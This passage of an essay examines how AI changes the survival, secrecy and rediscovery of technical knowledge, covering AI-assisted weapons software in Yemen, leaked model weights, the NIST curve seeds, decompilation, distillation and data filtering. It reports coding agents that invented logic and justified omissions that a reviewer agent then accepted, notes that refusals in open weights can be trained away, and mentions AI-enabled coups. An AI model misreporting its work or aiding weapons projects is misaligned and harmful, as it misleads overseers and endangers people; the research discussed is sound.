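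AI can already improve a procedure when it receives the results of experiments. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 work on a simple procedure for copying DNA in cells. Over several rounds, the model suggested changes and used the results to revise them, and it came up with a new mechanism that made the procedure more efficient. The staff at Stepnogorsk spent three years on this kind of trial and adjustment, though for a much more complicated process. A model that can do this well would supply some of the adaptation that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks instructions cannot provide.

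Such work needs results from physical experiments, which limits how fast it can go. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed answer almost instantly and very cheaply. A biological test is slow and expensive, and may settle only part of the question. She acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed several discoveries by AI systems, but finds that the evidence for AI repeatedly proposing an experiment, learning from the result and revising its idea is still often anecdotal. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly found that researchers use AI a great deal, but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

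Interpreting results is also difficult. Everyday experiments produce failed runs, unclear images and contradictory observations, while published papers usually show the clear images. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a test of how well AI agents handle such raw data in 100 routine tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports that successive models have improved but still have weaknesses. An agent that mistakes a failed experiment for a success would mislead a beginner as badly as one that recommends the wrong DNA.

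Automation also moves some of the hands-on knowledge to the laboratory's staff, who have to set up the robots, notice blocked tubes and repair the machines. Customers who send in work can do without those skills only because the staff have them. This lets the laboratory's owners check orders and refuse dangerous ones, which nobody can do when a person works alone at home. The protection would weaken if cheap, reliable machines let small groups run such laboratories themselves. Hong and colleagues did not give their participants automated equipment, so their trial did not test how far beginners could get with it.

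### Software for rockets in Yemen

AI has gone furthest towards replacing experts in technical work that needs hardly any manual skill. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude for three weapons programmes, all involving rockets or missiles. According to Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026), Claude helped the group write guidance software that would otherwise have required a team of engineers. Shalev (2026), in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, quotes Anthropic's description of Claude working "in place of human software engineers".

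A group in Houthi-held Yemen that tried to develop advanced weapons with AI test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that the group had not fielded a working weapon. The Iran-backed Houthi movement controls northern Yemen, but Shalev notes that Anthropic never named it as responsible.

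This is stronger evidence than the trials that AI can replace missing specialists, because the group had a real purpose and got as far as a launch. MacKenzie and Spinardi would have expected a newcomer without experienced engineers to spend years training some or to recruit them abroad. But software is an unusually favourable case. Once written, it consists entirely of explicit knowledge, and a programmer can run it on a computer and correct many mistakes before building anything. The Los Alamos designers' codes were also software, but they depended on past nuclear tests and on people who knew when to distrust them.

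The failure does not show that the group lacked hands-on skill. A rocket test can fail because of bad software, a badly made part or bad luck, and experienced engineers have failures too. The failure also does not show that better AI would have made the difference. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes the group, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of somebody copying a model's abilities, none of that misuse involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

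A failed launch can also teach the people who carried it out, if they can work out what went wrong. Livermore's bomb designers failed before they succeeded.

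## How AI affects forgetting, secrecy and rediscovery

Livermore's designers kept much of what they learned from failures in their heads, so it could be lost when they retired. Engineers who work through a failure with an AI model leave a transcript of their questions, wrong guesses and corrections, which anyone with access can store and copy. AI may therefore change how long knowledge lasts and who can get it, as well as how quickly beginners learn.

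### Copies that do not decay

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that advanced AI could preserve information, including a society's values, for millions or even billions of years. Part of their argument is that a written rule becomes hard to apply when nobody can ask the people who wrote it about cases they never imagined. For example, a ban on certain weapons may not make clear whether it covers one invented 500 years later. If people could store whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems designed for the purpose, they could run those minds again and ask them how the rule applies.

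The rest of the argument is about storage. Digital files also decay, but computers can correct the errors before they build up. Suppose that each year any given bit (a 0 or 1) in a stored file has a one in a thousand chance of flipping. An archive keeps five copies, compares them every year and corrects each bit to the majority value. A bit then goes wrong only if at least three copies flip it in the same year:

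chance of an error ≈ 10 × 0.001³ = 1 in 100 million

Over a thousand years, that adds up to about a one in 100,000 chance that a given bit is wrong. In a single unchecked copy, the chance would be 43 per cent. Medieval scribes preserved stories by recopying them, but each scribe also copied his predecessor's mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing copies in many places so that the archive could replace any lost to fire or war. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt an institution built this way.

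"Intelligent action" is a large exception. Ming officials and the South African government gave up technologies on purpose, and an owner can still delete an archive or stop paying for it. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently and that a person or machine keeps comparing them. Digital storage therefore protects knowledge much better against accidents than against people no longer wanting to keep it.

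A stored mind would preserve more knowledge than drawings do. If the workers who built the F-1 engine had explained their adjustments to such a mind, a later engineer could have asked it about them. But a stored mind could not have told anyone about the impurity in Fogbank, because nobody knew that it mattered. It would also need working computers, so a society that could no longer make chips might be unable to consult it.

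Digital minds of this kind don't exist yet, but AI companies already store something similar. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them. Anyone can download the file, every copy works as well as the original, and the company can't switch off a model running on someone else's computer. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but people who already had the file kept it.

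Published model weights fit Bostrom's claim better than almost any older technology because they are explicit knowledge that people can use without an apprenticeship. To remove a dangerous model, governments would have to search private computers, much as Bostrom imagined police searching homes for glass and batteries. More likely, people will abandon an old model for newer, better ones, which leaves the file intact.

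### Finding what people had forgotten

AI can also recover knowledge that nobody stored. In October 2026 a Claude model solved a puzzle about ECDSA, the most widely used standard for digital signatures based on elliptic curves. The US standards agency, NIST, adopted it in 2000. The curves are equations whose parameters must be chosen carefully. NIST's curves came from "seeds", 20-byte strings that a computer scrambles to produce one of the numbers in the equation. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to produce curves it could secretly break.

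The people who made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves had forgotten how they did it. The best story available, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had scrambled a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob Reiter, the Bob in that sentence, had written the code but didn't remember the details, and nobody could find it in the archives. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the missing sentences in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*.

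According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The NSA's program had read the time from the computer's clock, used it to start an ordinary random number generator, and tried each run of 20 bytes until one gave a valid curve, so the seeds did not come from sentences. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that he wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. The seed for the P-256 curve was the 1,842nd the program tried, starting from a clock reading in the early hours of 16 August 1997, Greenwich time.

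The answer also makes a backdoor implausible. The best-known theory of how the NSA might have cheated required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds, or more than a billion trillion. But 1997 and 1998 contain only about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could have picked any second, and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, it would have had about a billion choices (2³⁰), which Valsorda considers far too few to find a rare weak curve. The program produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the rest.

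In this case, a false memory had done more harm than no memory would have. Searchers looked for English sentences because of the joke, just as the navy turned to limes because of the acid theory of scurvy. It may have helped that nobody told Claude about the joke. Guesses were also unusually easy to check, because a wrong one has practically no chance of reproducing a published seed.

#### Old games

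Hobbyists use the same kind of check to recover the source code of old video games. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Buyers get only the instructions, so if the company loses the source code, the game still runs but is very hard to repair or move to a new machine. In "matching decompilation", volunteers write and revise new source code until the original compiler turns it into instructions that match the game's byte for byte.

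Reconstructing the source code of a moderately sized video game used to take a team of volunteers years. Some hobbyists do it to modify the games, while archivists want to recreate code that may be lost. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that recent AI models have made the work so easy that decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, announced its closure. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* adds that many of the celebrated results completed projects that volunteers had already worked on for five or six years. The AI agents did the last stretch, where such projects had usually stalled.

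In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Maurice Heumann (2026) describes setting three AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter and a fourth to review their work, at first without an automatic check. After a month they had covered about 80 per cent of the game, which could start up and load maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they treated as unnecessary. The reviewer often accepted these changes because the other agents had written comments justifying them. Heumann concluded that he needed a pass-or-fail test comparing each function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and reports that 83 per cent of its functions now match the original byte for byte.

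Even a perfect match recovers only part of what the programmers knew. It reproduces what the game does, but the compiler normally discards the programmers' comments, which might have explained their choices. The drawing of the F-1's injector plate has the same limitation. Still, a working program is far more useful than a plan of one. TechSpot expects the method to help with old business software, such as programs that process bank transactions overnight, because people can also run the old and new versions of these side by side and compare the results.

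#### The Herculaneum scrolls

The eruption of Vesuvius that buried Pompeii also turned a library of scrolls in nearby Herculaneum to charcoal. Excavators found the scrolls in the eighteenth century, but opening one usually damaged it badly, so hundreds remain rolled up. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, report the first complete reading of an unopened scroll.

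Researchers scanned the scroll with powerful X-rays at a research centre in Grenoble. Software, with corrections made by hand, then traced the crushed layers of papyrus and flattened them into a single image. The ink and the papyrus are both carbon, so the ink hardly shows up, and the researchers trained a neural network to detect it. Such a network could produce convincing letters that were never there. To prevent this, the researchers had it examine only tiny patches, each too small to contain a word, and never taught it what Greek letters look like. Nine specialists in ancient papyri then transcribed the text and checked one another's readings.

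The complete reading covers only what was left of the scroll. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026), earlier attempts to open it by hand had destroyed the outer layers, leaving a core about 8 centimetres tall out of an original 19 to 24. The core holds the lower parts of 22 columns from a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic philosopher. A better scan of a second scroll showed its ink directly, and the ink matched the text that an AI-assisted reading had found in 2023.

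Progress on other scrolls is slower. In November, *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) announced the first readable letters from another scroll. Several teams had found the same passage, but for almost a month the specialists could not agree on the letters after the first eight. A slightly clearer image settled the reading, and the phrase probably means "that which is in itself desirable".

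Many more texts may be recovered. Angelotti and colleagues count 179 unopened scrolls that could be complete or nearly so, with an estimated 21,000 to 36,000 columns of writing. Every text that scholars have identified from the library so far survives nowhere else. As with a lost medieval romance, nobody could rediscover such a book by studying nature. AI has therefore made some previously permanent losses reversible, as long as the object itself survived.

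That condition also applies to the seeds and the games. The published seeds, the compiled game and the inked papyrus give an AI system something to work from and a way to catch its mistakes. Nobody has a sample of Greek fire, so if a model suggested several recipes, no one could tell which was right.

### Secrets with fewer keepers

AI makes some secrets harder to keep, because when a company sells access to a strong model, other developers can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written, for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model in the researchers' first tests.

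*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on a stronger model's answers, as Alpaca was, picked up its style much better than its factual knowledge. Alpaca had therefore made the leak look worse than it was. But answers that include the reasoning can pass on more of a model's ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its own R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics. OpenAI had already decided to hide its o1 model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

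In distillation, a weaker model learns a stronger model's skill from examples, much as an apprentice learns from a master, so nobody has to put the skill into rules. What Polanyi called tacit knowledge passed slowly between people because a master could teach only a few apprentices at a time. A model can produce examples for any number of other models, including those of a rival that pays for access under another name.

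Within a laboratory, though, AI could make secrets easier to keep by reducing the number of people who need to know them. If AI agents had done most of the work at Los Alamos, the director might have needed only a handful of people, and the spy Klaus Fuchs might not have been among them. If each person who knows a secret has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, as in the earlier example, going from twenty people to three cuts the chance of a leak from 64 per cent to 14 per cent.

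In the past, a secret known to only three people might easily have died with them. AI would weaken that link between secrecy and loss, since a well-kept archive and a model trained on their work could preserve the knowledge after all three had died. A small group would no longer have to tell more people, and risk a leak, to keep the knowledge from being lost.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns about the political consequences of replacing human staff with AI. Large projects have always depended on staff who might object, resign or tell a journalist. A leader with a loyal AI workforce could do without most of them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that covert programmes fail because their leaders prefer loyalty to skill would also be weaker if the skilled workers were obedient machines.

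Secrecy in automated research has its own weak points. A thief who copies the weights gets all the knowledge stored in the model in one file, whereas Fuchs could pass on only what he had seen and understood. Large data centres are hard to hide. Above all, rivals with similar models may soon make the same discovery. GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography lasted about three years when its competitors were a few academics in California and Massachusetts. AI will probably make it easier to keep a discovery secret for a few months but harder to keep it exclusive for decades, though no public case has tested this yet.

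### Doctors who stop looking

AI may also cause people to forget. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the three months before the system was introduced with the three months after. The nineteen doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the later period they used the AI on some days and worked without it on others.

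| Colonoscopies | Number | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than they had three months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's markings and looked less carefully without them.

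The last row is a reason for caution. If the AI helps doctors and nothing else had changed, the detection rate with the AI should have been higher than the rate before it arrived, but it was lower. The centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period against 795 in the earlier one, and hurried doctors may miss more. Deskilling or the heavier workload could have lowered both of the later rates, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors' detection rate would have recovered if the AI had been withdrawn.

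A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided the harm. Harm to learners may matter more for the survival of a skill than what happened to the Polish doctors, because a trade can cope with experts who are out of practice but not with a generation that never learned.

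#### Models of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models how a society's knowledge changes when AI makes common answers easier to get. In the model, people can learn from the full range of human knowledge or pay less for an AI summary that covers only the more common ideas. Each person chooses sensibly, but as more people choose the summary, rare ideas drop out of circulation. In the main simulation, making the AI option 20 per cent cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount.

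Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. When people work out an answer to their own problem, they also add a little to shared knowledge, for instance by discussing the answer with colleagues. If an AI agent solves the problem for them, they don't make that effort or the contribution that comes with it, and shared knowledge is lost faster than people replace it. Because shared knowledge also makes each person's own effort more productive, its decline discourages effort further, and beyond a certain point shared knowledge disappears altogether. In this model, people can be better off with moderately accurate AI than with very accurate AI.

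There is some evidence for the by-product. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available. The end of decomp.dev looks like another example. Koebler reports that its administrator told users AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". More games now have source code, but beginners have fewer people to learn decompilation from.

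Both models leave out the important possibility that AI adds to knowledge as well as passing it on. Claude's answer about the seeds was new, and Anthropic published it. If AI systems keep making discoveries and people publish them, the shared stock of knowledge could grow even while fewer people understand it. Knowledge would then depend more on machines, as copying DNA already does, and people could lose the ability to use it if the machines failed or their owner withdrew them.

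### Leaving knowledge out

People can also make AI systems ignorant on purpose. Companies usually train a model on as much text as they can and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but once the weights are public, anyone can train the refusals away. Developers can instead try to make a trained model forget a subject, but a little further training often brings the knowledge back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which automatic filters had removed documents relevant to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did far worse on questions about the hazardous subject, but their scores on unrelated questions were not noticeably lower.

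The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of material they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as the earlier defences had withstood. That is a useful delay, though someone with enough suitable text and computing power could presumably train them for longer. It seems to be much harder to restore knowledge that was left out of a model's training than knowledge the model was trained to withhold.

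O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the question, so a model connected to a search engine could look up what its developers had left out. The researchers recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. The models they tested were also small, with about 7 billion weights each. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, which developers cannot remove entirely without making the model useless to doctors and researchers.

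Filtering also affects only the models whose developers do it. The documents remain in libraries and on the internet, so another company can train a model on them. If it published the weights, they would be as hard to recall as LLaMA's.
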